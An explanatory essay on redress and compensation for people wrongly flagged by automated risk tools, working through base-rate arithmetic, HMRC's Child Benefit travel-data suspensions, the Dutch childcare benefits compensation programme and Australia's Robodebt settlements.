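# Redress and compensation for people wrongly harmed by automated risk predictions

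## What a wrong flag is and what redress can consist of

Governments, police forces, insurers and lenders use risk tools, which are systems that score or sort people by how likely they are to have done something unwanted, or to do it later. Benefit agencies use them to look for fraud, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and banks to estimate who will default. A flag is an output that singles a person out, and it has consequences such as a check, a stopped payment, a refused loan or a visit from the police. Some people who are flagged have done nothing wrong. Redress is everything an organisation does afterwards to put right its decision about such a person, from reversing it to paying for the damage.

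### Scores, thresholds and the base rate

Many risk tools give each person a score, and the organisation picks a threshold above which people are flagged. A false positive is someone who is flagged although the suspicion about them is untrue or they would not have done what the tool predicted.

Suppose a benefits agency runs a tool over 1,000,000 recipients, of whom 1% (the base rate) are committing fraud. The tool flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest recipients.

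| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing fraud | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flagged people, 9,000 are committing fraud, so the tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 15%. Precision is low because there are 99 honest recipients for every dishonest one, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high detection rate among the dishonest. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, precision is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If 10% of recipients were committing fraud instead of 1%, the same tool would have a precision of 67%.

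*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the "base-rate trap". Better software can only partly solve it, because even extremely accurate mass screening produces a large number of false positives (*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, 2025). An agency that chooses a threshold is also choosing how many honest people to burden for each dishonest one it catches. A higher threshold lowers that number but misses more fraud. Say that a stricter setting catches 60% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest people. The agency then flags 6,000 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly. Precision rises to 38%, but 4,000 people committing fraud go unnoticed, up from 1,000.

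Agencies often don't know their base rate well. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions reports in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) that it overpaid 3.2% of its benefit spending in the year to spring 2026 through fraud and error. That is a share of money, not of people, and it includes honest mistakes. The department gets the figure by reviewing a representative sample of claims. This is the right method because an agency that counts only the fraud among its flags learns nothing about the people it didn't flag.

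Precision can also drop between a trial and real use. The DWP justified a tool for housing benefit with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases involved the wrong amount of benefit, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). But over the next three years, two-thirds of the claims the tool flagged were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

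If ten agencies each ran a tool with a 5% false positive rate on the same honest people, and the errors were independent, about 40% of those people would get at least one wrong flag. The errors would probably not be independent, because tools that share data tend to make the same mistakes. Fewer people would then get wrong flags, but they would get them repeatedly.

### From a flag to a debt

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most claimants lose their entitlement if they move abroad, and many don't report the move. To find them, HMRC piloted the use of travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, in 2024, and began using the records on a much larger scale in August 2025. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's spending watchdog, gives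 an unusually full account of what happened next. The tool matched data and didn't produce a statistical score, but the people it flagged went through the same sequence of events as they would have if a score had flagged them.

One of them, a childminder from East Yorkshire, said in GB News' *Thousands lose payments after being wrongly targeted in major crackdown, Labour admits* that she had no passport and had not left the country in three years. The travel data had known weaknesses. They recorded intended journeys, so a cancelled holiday could look like a departure, and they covered only flights, so they missed returns by ferry. Some records were wrong or belonged to somebody else, which seems the most likely explanation in her case.

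A human could have stopped the process at this point. In the pilot, experienced staff first looked for signs of current UK employment in PAYE, the payroll tax system, and dropped 12% of the matches as a result. Those staff were not available for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. As more claimants telephoned, HMRC ran a simplified version after all and automatically restored 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of the 23,794 it had suspended. Running that check earlier could have spared those families a letter. The childminder might still have received one, because PAYE does not cover the self-employed and many childminders are self-employed.

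HMRC suspended payment at once and gave claimants a month to prove that they lived in the UK. It asked for a letter from a school, bank statements, a summary from the family doctor and return tickets, which were hard to produce for a trip that never took place. Anyone whose supposed journey was to the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend payments, but staff who have nothing to compare a flag with can do little except act on it.

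If a claimant did not answer, HMRC ended the payments. It also considers recovering past overpayments from people it finds ineligible, so a flagged person who misses a letter may end up owing money without anyone establishing where she lives. Other agencies add a penalty. *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports that the DWP has cancelled almost 200 fines from 2023 to 2025 because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence". Someone reading the file before each fine was issued could have caught these problems too.

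Losing income also causes further harm. HMRC's claimants described sudden shortages of money and the stress of having to document their ordinary lives. Delay makes this worse. In *Risky business*, Stevens quotes a member of parliament whose constituents had lost their universal credit, the main UK working-age benefit, for up to 11 months after a DWP team suspected fraud. Back payment after such a delay doesn't undo a missed rent payment or an expensive loan.

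HMRC's chief executive told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that by late July 2026 it had closed about 23,700 cases and confirmed some 14,400 claimants as eligible (Marks, 2026). That puts precision at 39%. The true figure may be higher, because HMRC had begun to accept confirmation by telephone, which probably let some ineligible people through. It may also be lower, because some of those classed as ineligible may be eligible people who never replied. The number classed as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300 between March and July, when the figures began to include requests for reconsideration.

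HMRC has since restored the early employment check and now gives people a month to respond before it stops any money. The second change matters more for redress, because an honest family that is wrongly flagged then has to do some paperwork but doesn't lose its income. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar order of events for the US food-assistance programme, in which a language model looks for discrepancies in a case file and an experienced reviewer examines each one before the agency authorises payment. The simulation assumes that 80% of the flags are right. The housing benefit pilot is a reason to be cautious about that assumption, but in this design a false positive mostly takes up the reviewer's time.

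### Three kinds of error

The childminder's case was a wrong finding about the present. She lived in the UK or she didn't, and somebody could find out.

A wrong prediction about the future is harder to correct. If a court detains a man because a tool rates him likely to reoffend, nobody will learn whether he would have reoffended, so he may never be able to prove that the prediction was wrong in his case. He can still show that the tool used false information about him or that the procedure was unfair.

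In other cases, the calculation is correct but the rule behind it is false or unlawful. The best-known example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by spreading yearly income evenly over fortnights and used no prediction model. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a risk tool, which selected some families for checks, and a harsh reading of the law, which turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. The British Post Office scandal also comes up in discussions of automated injustice, although it involved faulty bookkeeping rather than prediction. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted subpostmasters, the people who ran local branches, of theft and fraud. The case is relevant here because of the compensation schemes that followed.

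The kind of error affects what redress has to do. Correcting wrong findings requires somebody to look at each person's facts. A wrong rule wrongs everyone the agency applied it to, so one judgment or policy decision can in principle settle all the cases. The boundary between the two is not always sharp. HMRC sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them, or 90%, turned out to be eligible. Many people there fly out and come home through Ireland across an open land border, and the data could not show the land crossing. An inference that fails nine times in ten for an identifiable group is close to being a wrong rule, and HMRC has in effect treated it as one by no longer opening enquiries on Northern Ireland claimants whose recorded journey was to Ireland.

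### Forms of redress

The aim, according to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Principles for Remedy*, the guidance of the body that handles complaints about UK government departments, is to return people to the position they would have been in without the mistake, and to compensate them where that is impossible. Several distinct things fall under this:

- Reversal changes the decision, for example by restarting a benefit.
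- Restitution gives back what the organisation took or withheld.
- Compensation is money for harm beyond that, such as debt, lost work, distress or lost liberty.
- An apology acknowledges the wrong. In English law it does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.
- Correction of records removes the suspicion from the file, where it might otherwise set off the next flag.

The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) gives a longer list, which adds rehabilitation, such as psychological care and legal help, and guarantees that the wrong will not happen again. The UN wrote it for gross violations of human rights, so it does not apply to a suspended benefit, but it is a fair list of what people may need after a serious wrong. Terminology varies in the literature on AI. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) uses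 "repair" for returning a person to a prior state and "reparation" for compensation, while *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) counts the reversal of a decision as restitution.

Restitution and compensation should be treated separately because they reach very different numbers of people. HMRC, which held the records and knew the sums, backdated payments for the claimants it confirmed as eligible. Compensation was open only to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed roughly 14,100 people as eligible and paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 of them. That is about £63 each, or a little over two weeks of benefit for one child. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation had stayed low. This could mean that most families suffered little beyond the delay. It could equally mean that few knew they could claim, or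 that few thought £63 was worth providing more evidence for. The totals are consistent with all three explanations.

### Three routes

The most direct route is an administrative appeal, which asks the deciding body, or a tribunal above it, to look at the decision again. HMRC's claimants could ask for a "mandatory reconsideration" and appeal after that. An appeal works well for reversal and restitution, but it usually doesn't compensate people for the consequences of the decision. HMRC handled compensation under a separate policy.

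A lawsuit can bring compensation, but the claimant has to prove a legal wrong and pay for the case. Claimants can share that burden by suing as a group. In 2017, 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office in the High Court, and in December 2019 they settled for £58 million.

Compensation schemes are the remaining route. A government may set one up because ministers choose to, an inquiry recommends it, or a court or parliament requires it, and it need not accept legal liability to do so (National Audit Office, *Lessons learned*, 2024). Some schemes deal with one past event, while others stay open permanently for a type of harm that can recur. A no-fault scheme pays without proof that anyone acted wrongly.

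The routes affect one another. The subpostmasters' settlement obliged the Post Office to create a scheme for people who had not sued, and that scheme excluded the 555 litigants. The government promised them further compensation only in March 2022, and their own scheme opened a year later.

### Four questions for any design

Any system of redress has to settle who counts as wronged, who must prove it, how much they get and who pays.

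In the example of the million recipients, 49,500 people are false positives, but those whose files an agency quietly checks and clears may not suffer any noticeable harm. A scheme could cover every wrong flag, or only those that led to a loss. It could also cover relatives and carers, as the UK's scheme for patients infected by contaminated blood does, according to the National Audit Office's *Government’s compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026).

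British compensation schemes have tended to require strong proof at first and lower the standard later. The Windrush scheme compensates long-settled immigrants who suffered losses because they could not document their legal status. Eighteen months after it opened, it moved to a "balance of probabilities" test, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. The National Audit Office found that several earlier schemes lowered their standard of evidence after launch, and later ones began with the lower standard. A lower standard speeds up payment but lets in more mistaken or fraudulent claims.

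An agency can assess each person's actual loss, use a tariff with a set amount for each type of harm, or pay everyone who qualifies the same flat rate. Instead of a full assessment, subpostmasters in the group lawsuit could take a fixed £75,000, and those with overturned convictions could take £600,000. An agency can assess 51 claimants in detail, but it would need a small bureaucracy to do the same for 49,500, and a larger one if other agencies ran similar tools.

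Taxpayers usually fund redress, though levies on firms fund some schemes in financial services. Who pays also affects how an organisation uses its tool. In the mathematical model of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations chooses severe penalties and little checking, whereas a planner who counts that harm checks more and punishes less. HMRC's business case put the return on its travel-data exercise at about 14 to 1. Such a ratio compares the fraud and error prevented with the agency's own spending, so it leaves out the hours that eligible families spent on the forms.

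## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its compensation programme

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded that parents who had made small mistakes or none repay their childcare benefits. The practice became widely known in 2018, the state began to compensate parents in 2020, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The case is useful evidence on how redress works when tens of thousands of people apply for it at once, because the compensation programme publishes detailed figures.

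### How small mistakes became large debts

Working parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit as a monthly advance. The amount depends on their income and childcare costs, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax authority calculates the final amount after the year ends, so parents can learn long afterwards that they have to repay some of the money.

In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1, and officials examined those with the highest scores without knowing why they had scored highly. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and low income also raised the score. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory,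 because the right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, not citizenship. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Officials also selected people without using the model. A unit called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) pursued childcare agencies that it suspected of helping parents cheat. It stopped benefits for an agency's customers as a group, and each parent then had to prove their innocence.

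The size of the debts resulted from how the authority interpreted the law. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the benefit covers 90%. A parent receives €9,000 in advances and owes the childminder the other €1,000, but has proof of paying only €800 of it. If the benefit is based on the costs she can prove, she is entitled to 90% of €9,800 and has to return €180. The authority held that such a parent was entitled to nothing and reclaimed the full €9,000.

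Officials could then label a parent's conduct "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*). A parent with this label could not get a personal payment plan, and the authority refused to take part in a settlement with her other creditors, so she had to repay the whole sum at once, even if she could not afford to.

For a long time, appeals did not help parents. The Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for these disputes, accepted the authority's view that the law required full recovery and left judges no room to consider the effect on a family. A parent could therefore lose even if she was right about every fact of her case. In October 2019 the Council abandoned this position and ruled that the authority could reduce a benefit proportionately. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the legislature, the administration and the courts had all contributed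 to the injustice.

### The model's share of the harm

No one has quantified how much of this the model caused. The compensation records can't be used to work it out, because no ground for compensation depends on whether the model had flagged the parent. Parents qualify on grounds of bias, excessively harsh application of the law, or a wrongful "intent or gross negligence" label. Bias is judged by what officials did after selecting someone. Signs of it include stopping a benefit without looking at the individual, demanding too many documents, failing to ask for a missing one, and refusing a benefit over the slightest irregularity. The programme also covers debts going back to 2006, seven years before the authority introduced the model.

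The risk model affected who suffered. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 complaints from parents alleging racial discrimination. It found unlawful indirect discrimination in 27 and direct discrimination in one, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report by the junior minister in charge of the recovery programme. Parents who complain of discrimination are not a random sample, and officials selected people too, so the discrimination found in these rulings can't be attributed to the model alone.

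The law and the officials who applied it therefore seem to be the main reason the harm was so large, while the model partly determined who was harmed. Under a proportional rule, the parent in the example would have received a bill for €180, even if the same model had selected them. If the authority had kept the all-or-nothing rule but chosen whom to check at random, it would still have ruined families, though foreign nationals and people with low incomes would have borne less of the burden.

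### The €30,000 minimum and the two assessments

When the government decided to compensate parents, it expected several thousand victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). In December 2020 it promised each victim at least €30,000. By the deadline at the end of 2023, more than 68,000 parents had applied, and late applicants brought the total to 69,577.

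A new organisation, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), judges the applications in two steps. It first uses a quick test to decide whether a parent gets the €30,000 straight away. A full assessment follows, which is also open to parents who fail the first test. A personal case officer goes through the tax authority's systems year by year and writes down the parent's account. If UHT finds that the state wronged the parent, the case officer apologises on its behalf. An independent committee reviews every rejection UHT proposes, and in 2025 it disagreed with slightly more than 3%.

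By the end of 2025, UHT had finished nearly all the assessments and recognised 43,753 parents, or 63% of those who applied. The average award was about €40,400.

A recognised parent gets back the money she wrongly lost. UHT adds 25% of that sum for material damage, and €500 for distress for each half-year from the first adverse letter to the decision on her full assessment. If the total is below €30,000, UHT raises it to that amount.

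Take a parent who wrongly lost €8,000, received the first letter in July 2014 and got her decision in July 2024:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money returned | €8,000 |
| Material damage (25% of €8,000) | €2,000 |
| Distress (20 half-years at €500) | €10,000 |
| Total under the formula, before interest | €20,000 |
| Top-up to the minimum | €10,000 |
| Award | €30,000 |

Over the same ten years, a parent who lost €1,000 would also receive €30,000, because the formula gives more than the minimum only when the loss exceeds €16,000. In practice, the programme pays a flat amount for smaller losses and a formula-based amount for larger ones, and 61% of recognised parents received no more than €30,000. Each extra year before a decision adds €1,000 for distress to the formula, but parents whose total stays below the minimum receive nothing extra for the delay.

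Setting a minimum let UHT pay parents before it knew what they had lost. Some 3,337 parents took the €30,000 and waived the full assessment, so UHT did not have to calculate their losses.

The quick test also missed eligible parents. By March 2026, the full assessment had recognised 14,805 parents whom the quick test had turned down, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the junior minister's answers to questions from the lower house.

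That is a third of everyone it recognised. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the first test. Roughly 42% of those who carried on succeeded. At the same rate, about 2,200 of those who gave up would also have succeeded, though people with weak cases were probably more likely to give up.

### Objections and missed deadlines

A parent who disagrees with a decision can object to UHT. By the end of 2025 people had filed 19,903 objections, and 8,703 of them were still open. Nearly half of the closed ones ended without a formal decision, often because UHT and the parent had reached a settlement. Of the objections that UHT decided, 37% succeeded at least in part. Most of these corrected a calculation or added a year that nobody had assessed. Only 92 parents who had failed the full assessment gained recognition by objecting.

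By law, UHT has 12 weeks to decide an objection when it consults an advisory committee, and it can add six. In late 2025 the committee alone took an average of 21 weeks from receiving a complete file. Assembling a file took an average of 91 days in 2025. Some files run to more than a thousand pages, and staff have to black out other people's details. UHT tried handing objections to an outside firm, but computer problems and difficult handovers cancelled out any gain. Parents gave the full assessment an average mark of 7.1 out of 10, but 41% gave the objection procedure a failing mark.

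Under Dutch law, a person whose decision is overdue can send the agency a notice of default. If the agency continues to delay, it owes her a penalty, and she can ask a court to set a deadline. Parents and others sent UHT 52,163 such notices, and it paid €59 million in penalties. Courts set UHT 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083 of them (79%).

The Council of State ruled in June 2026 that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The following month, the junior minister conceded in a letter to parliament that the system had not been scalable enough for so many parents (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). A court order can move one file to the front of a queue, but when thousands of files have such orders, they cannot all be handled first, and the penalties only add to the cost for taxpayers.

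### Additional damage and the Van Dam advice

An award of €40,400 does not make up for a lost house or a failed business. Parents with larger losses could go to the Committee for Actual Damage, which examined each person's circumstances and advised UHT on an amount. It had given 276 recommendations by the end of 2022 and 1,403 by the end of 2025, when about 9,000 parents were still waiting. At the 2025 pace of roughly 550 recommendations a year, the queue would have taken 16 years to clear. The ministry estimated ten to twenty years.

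In January 2025 the Van Dam committee advised the government to replace the various procedures with two routes that share one generous set of flat-rate amounts, and the government accepted. One route runs through Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where parents tell their stories and an analyst works out the damage from them. The other is MijnHerstel, an online service of the ministry, where parents enter the events themselves.

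Both routes require little evidence. A parent has to make it plausible that an event happened, such as losing a job, and the scheme then presumes that the reclaimed benefit caused it. People who repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years get this presumption only if the authority stopped their benefit while they were using childcare, if it took at least a year to put things right, or if they were living at or below the subsistence level. Otherwise they have to explain why a small debt did so much damage.

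An individual calculation for losses that the flat amounts don't cover opened in the summer of 2026. Parents have to show that both the cause and the amount of the loss are plausible. A parent who turns down a flat-rate offer to use this procedure cannot go back to the offer and may receive less, as the ministry warned in an earlier letter of March 2026, also titled *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The scheme deliberately includes this risk to keep the slow procedure for people who are confident that their losses are unusually large.

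Flat-rate compensation in this system can be large because a parent can add up the amounts for several events. The average settlement through SGH was more than €76,000 on top of the basic award, and 319 of the 1,411 settlements after the pilot phase exceeded €100,000.

Settlements through SGH have also been much slower than planned. The plan for 2025 was 14,000, and the foundation achieved just over 1,300. The ministry attributes this to fewer parents entering the route than SGH had forecast, and to rules on access and checking that changed during the year. Until August 2025, for instance, the ministry reviewed every damage calculation itself. The staffing plan for 2026 suggests a more basic limit. Fixed amounts reduce the argument over money, but someone still has to listen to each parent and reconstruct what happened to her. The plan provides for about 120 analysts to produce some 4,600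 settlements, or 39 per analyst per year.

### Where the money went

The programme had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which just over €1.7 billion was basic compensation. Much of the rest can be pieced together from the numbers of recipients and the average amounts:

| Item | Approximate amount to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Basic compensation | €1.7 billion |
| Cancelled debts to public bodies | €1.06 billion |
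| Payments to 115,368 children, about €7,000 each | €0.8 billion |
| Private debts paid off or refunded | €0.22 billion |
| Additional damage settled through SGH or negotiated with lawyers | €0.15 billion |
| Penalties for late decisions | €0.06 billion |
| Payments to 5,261 former partners, €10,000 each | €0.05 billion |
| Remainder | €2.8 billion |

The remainder has to cover support from municipalities, awards made on the advice of the Committee for Actual Damage, legal aid, help for parents abroad and the cost of running the programme. UHT grew from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025. The remainder is larger if the €6.9 billion does not include the cancelled public debts at their full value.

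The compensation programme's budget from 2026 onwards is about €4.3 billion. The ministry expects to spend around 55% of it on compensation for additional damage, 20% on other payments and support, and 25% on administration.

### Payments to people who were not victims

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents had not been victims. It relied on seven people closely involved in the programme and on internal emails and memos. If the number is right, the state paid these parents at least €600 million. The full cost would be higher, because recognised parents can also get debt relief and payments for their children, and can claim for additional damage.

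The dispute is about missing letters that asked parents for documents. The tax authority had often stopped a benefit because a parent had not responded to such a letter. UHT considered the decision justified only if it could find a copy of the letter. If there was no copy and the parent said in the interview that she had never received the letter, UHT believed her and concluded that the authority had been biased. NL Times, which summarises NRC's findings in English, calls the missing document a "stop letter".

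According to the ministry's letter of March 2026, this policy rested on a mistaken assumption made in 2020. The authority had a database of the letters it had sent and the replies it had received, and was still using it in its daily work. But officials assumed that there was no central record of correspondence for the mass process, in which computers generated many of the letters. CAF, which had handled its files by hand, had kept no such record, and the systems officials consulted showed only letters sent from 2017 onwards.

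Accounts differ on who knew about the records. NRC's sources say that officials gave warnings from the beginning, and that successive junior ministers knew of the records and blocked their use. The Ministry of Finance acknowledges internal warnings that the policy was too generous and that it was implausible for so many letters to have gone missing. It says that only one warning before 2024 mentioned that such records existed, and that a concrete report in the summer of 2024 led it to call in the government's internal auditors. In February 2026 the auditors found the database reliable, but they drew no conclusions about individual parents.

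The ministry calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. It mainly argues that a record of a standard letter proves only that the authority sent it. Some parents replied in their own words or handed in papers at an office, and staff didn't always register these responses properly. UHT also stopped looking for other grounds once it had recognised a parent over a missing letter, so a parent whose letter turns up may still have been a victim for another reason. The ministry concludes that nobody can know the number without repeating every full assessment, which it refuses to do. Parents keep the money unless they deliberately gave false information or should have known that they had no right to it. UHT will use the database only in objections and court cases, and perhaps to limit further payments under later schemes.

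The argument about individual cases is sound, and NRC's figure is best read as an estimate by insiders. But if the number is unknowable, the Ministerie van Financiën can hardly know that the figure is wrong. The ministry could also estimate the share of wrong payments to within about five percentage points by fully reassessing 400 randomly chosen parents, and it could promise in advance to take nothing back. It objects that reassessment would cause great unrest among parents. That is a serious objection to repeating 44,000 assessments, but it is weaker for a sample of 400.

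UHT had no comparable safeguard against errors in the parents' favour, because the independent committee examined proposed rejections but not proposed awards. The reasons were that the state had disbelieved these parents for years and that a second false accusation would have been worse than an undeserved payment. Still, UHT repeated one of the tax authority's mistakes in reverse. When it found no letter from the authority on file, it concluded that none had been sent, as the authority had done with parents' replies.

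Many of the 14,805 parents who failed the first test and passed the full assessment are surely victims whom the first test missed. The ministry attributes the different results to the full assessment's extra time, information and room for the parent's story. But the parent's story also triggered the presumption about missing letters, so some of the 14,805 are probably among those whom NRC's sources consider wrongly paid. The published figures don't show how many. About 29,000 parents passed the first test, so those wrongly paid could in theory include anywhere from none to all of the 14,805. That figure is therefore the most victims the first test could have missed among parents who continued to the full assessment, and a poor basis for claiming that quick tests overlook one victim in three.

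Generosity towards victims has become a political issue. In a March debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), the member of parliament Simon Ceulemans complained that municipalities were handing out luxury goods because nobody dared to refuse a victim. Lisa Westerveld asked whether parliament had caused waste of another kind by requiring so much accounting that the schemes now cost more to run than people received from them.

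### The programme in late 2026

The government still aims to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027. More than 20,000 parents had applied for compensation for additional damage by June 2026, and the ministry expects the total to reach about 26,000. SGH was closing around 300 cases a month in September and would need to close at least 675 a month to meet the target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At the September pace, it would settle about 4,500 cases in the remaining fifteen months, rather than the roughly 10,000 needed. The junior minister has appointed a task force to speed up the process.

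Four out of five parents choose SGH, although MijnHerstel applies the same principles and can make an offer within a month, a third of the time SGH needs. In September the member of parliament Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, put the wait before SGH even starts on a claim at 180 days. Parents may prefer to talk to a person, or may not want to enter their losses on a website of the ministry that wronged them.

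According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), by October the programme was expected to miss its target, and the junior minister estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. A bill that the government sent to parliament that month is unlikely to change this, because the bottleneck is in assessing damage. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the bill sets out the steps, time limits and help available when municipalities support parents, and gives parents abroad the same conditions and time limits.

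Payment cannot repair some of the harm. Authorities placed children of affected parents in care. In the March debate, the member of parliament Ergin spoke of 3,500 children and said research had found that only 5% had returned home. The 3,500 figure does not indicate how many would have gone into care anyway. A committee chaired by Hamer examined these placements. In September 2026, the government reported on its measures for the young people concerned in a letter reproduced as 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026). The letter describes an accumulation of state interventions that began with the wrongful reclaims.

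Claims for the children's losses may also change the cost of the programme. UHT has recognised 122,715 children, who receive a flat payment of up to €10,000, depending on age. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by the children of one affected parent (questions to the government by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). If the ruling stands and even a small share of the recognised children claim their actual losses, the state will have to assess those losses individually, which it has just tried to stop doing for their parents.

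### How far the Dutch experience carries over

Some of the Dutch findings are informative even without a comparison to another country. An organisation with more than 2,000 staff missed four out of five court deadlines, and a committee that examined each person's losses handled about 550 cases a year. Any government that plans to assess tens of thousands of people individually needs to explain why it would do better.

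It is harder to say which design would have worked best. The Dutch government changed the routes for additional damage several times, and the ministry believes that some parents waited because they expected a better one to open. The slow pace therefore reflects these changes as well as the routes themselves. No comparable group of parents received, say, €15,000 without any assessment, so nobody can tell whether a smaller, faster payment would have satisfied them. The state was also trying to regain trust after a scandal that had brought down a government, so it readily gave parents the benefit of the doubt. A government under less pressure might make the opposite mistake and turn away many genuine victims.

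Evidence was a problem partly because UHT had to reconstruct events from as long ago as 2005, when staff handled some files by hand. An agency that logs every flag, letter and reply would need to rely less on memory or presumption, provided the people running the compensation scheme know about the logs and use them.

The programme ran most smoothly where nobody had to prove a loss. UHT used its own records to find most of the children, and 99% of those it knew of had a decision by the end of 2025. It also found about 4,800 people who had wrongly received the "intent or gross negligence" label over other benefits, such as rent and healthcare support, and paid them without waiting for an application. The Dutch state later took a similar approach when refunding students it had wrongly checked for fraud. UHT uses algorithms to help determine who falls under a scheme, but staff make the decisions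 and audit samples of the results. This approach works when the records identify the people and everyone in a category can receive a standard amount, as with wrongful labels but not lost businesses.

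## Robodebt in Australia and its two class action settlements

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an unlawful calculation to demand money from about 433,000 benefit recipients under a debt-recovery scheme now known as Robodebt. Australia at first returned only what it had taken, plus an amount in place of interest, whereas the Dutch state promised each victim a minimum sum before it knew what they had lost. In 2025, after a public inquiry had exposed what officials knew, Australia agreed to pay for other harm as well.

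### Income averaging

The benefits depended on what recipients earned each fortnight, which they reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. The tax office held totals for longer periods. Robodebt's software divided the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with the person's reports.

A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging would treat her as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

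| Per fortnight | Working half | Jobless half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit properly due and paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Earnings under averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due under averaging | A$100 | A$100 |

Averaging makes it appear that she received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,200, although every payment was correct. Crediting her with A$100 for each fortnight she worked would not fix the calculation, because it would put her entitlement for the year at A$2,600 instead of A$6,500. A benefit cannot fall below zero, so most of her earnings in the half of the year she worked had no effect on it. Averaging moves some of those earnings into fortnights where they reduce her benefit.

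The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many benefit recipients have casual or seasonal work, as Justice Murphy pointed out when approving the first settlement in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021). Robodebt automated a false rule, so a more accurate computer would have produced the same debts.

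The scheme also made recipients disprove the debt. The department wrote to tell them that the two sets of figures differed and asked them to explain why. If they didn't provide enough information, it treated the averaged income as real and demanded repayment. It looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. People might therefore need payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, describes how some people could not reply because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

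The government took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. SBS reported that Felicity Button, later a lead applicant in the class action, had corresponded with the agency for nearly a year and had already agreed to pay A$20 a week when money unexpectedly left her account in September 2017. In all, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people.

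Nobody knows how many of the averaged debts were false positives. The government eventually cancelled them without recalculating them, so some people who had been overpaid must have benefited too. This was a consequence of correcting a false rule in one step, which also spared hundreds of thousands of people another request for payslips.

### Why successful appeals did not stop the scheme

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which independently reviewed government decisions. From 2016 its members repeatedly questioned the legal basis for averaging. On 8 March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The later inquiry identified at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled on the practice, according to a minister's remarks in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

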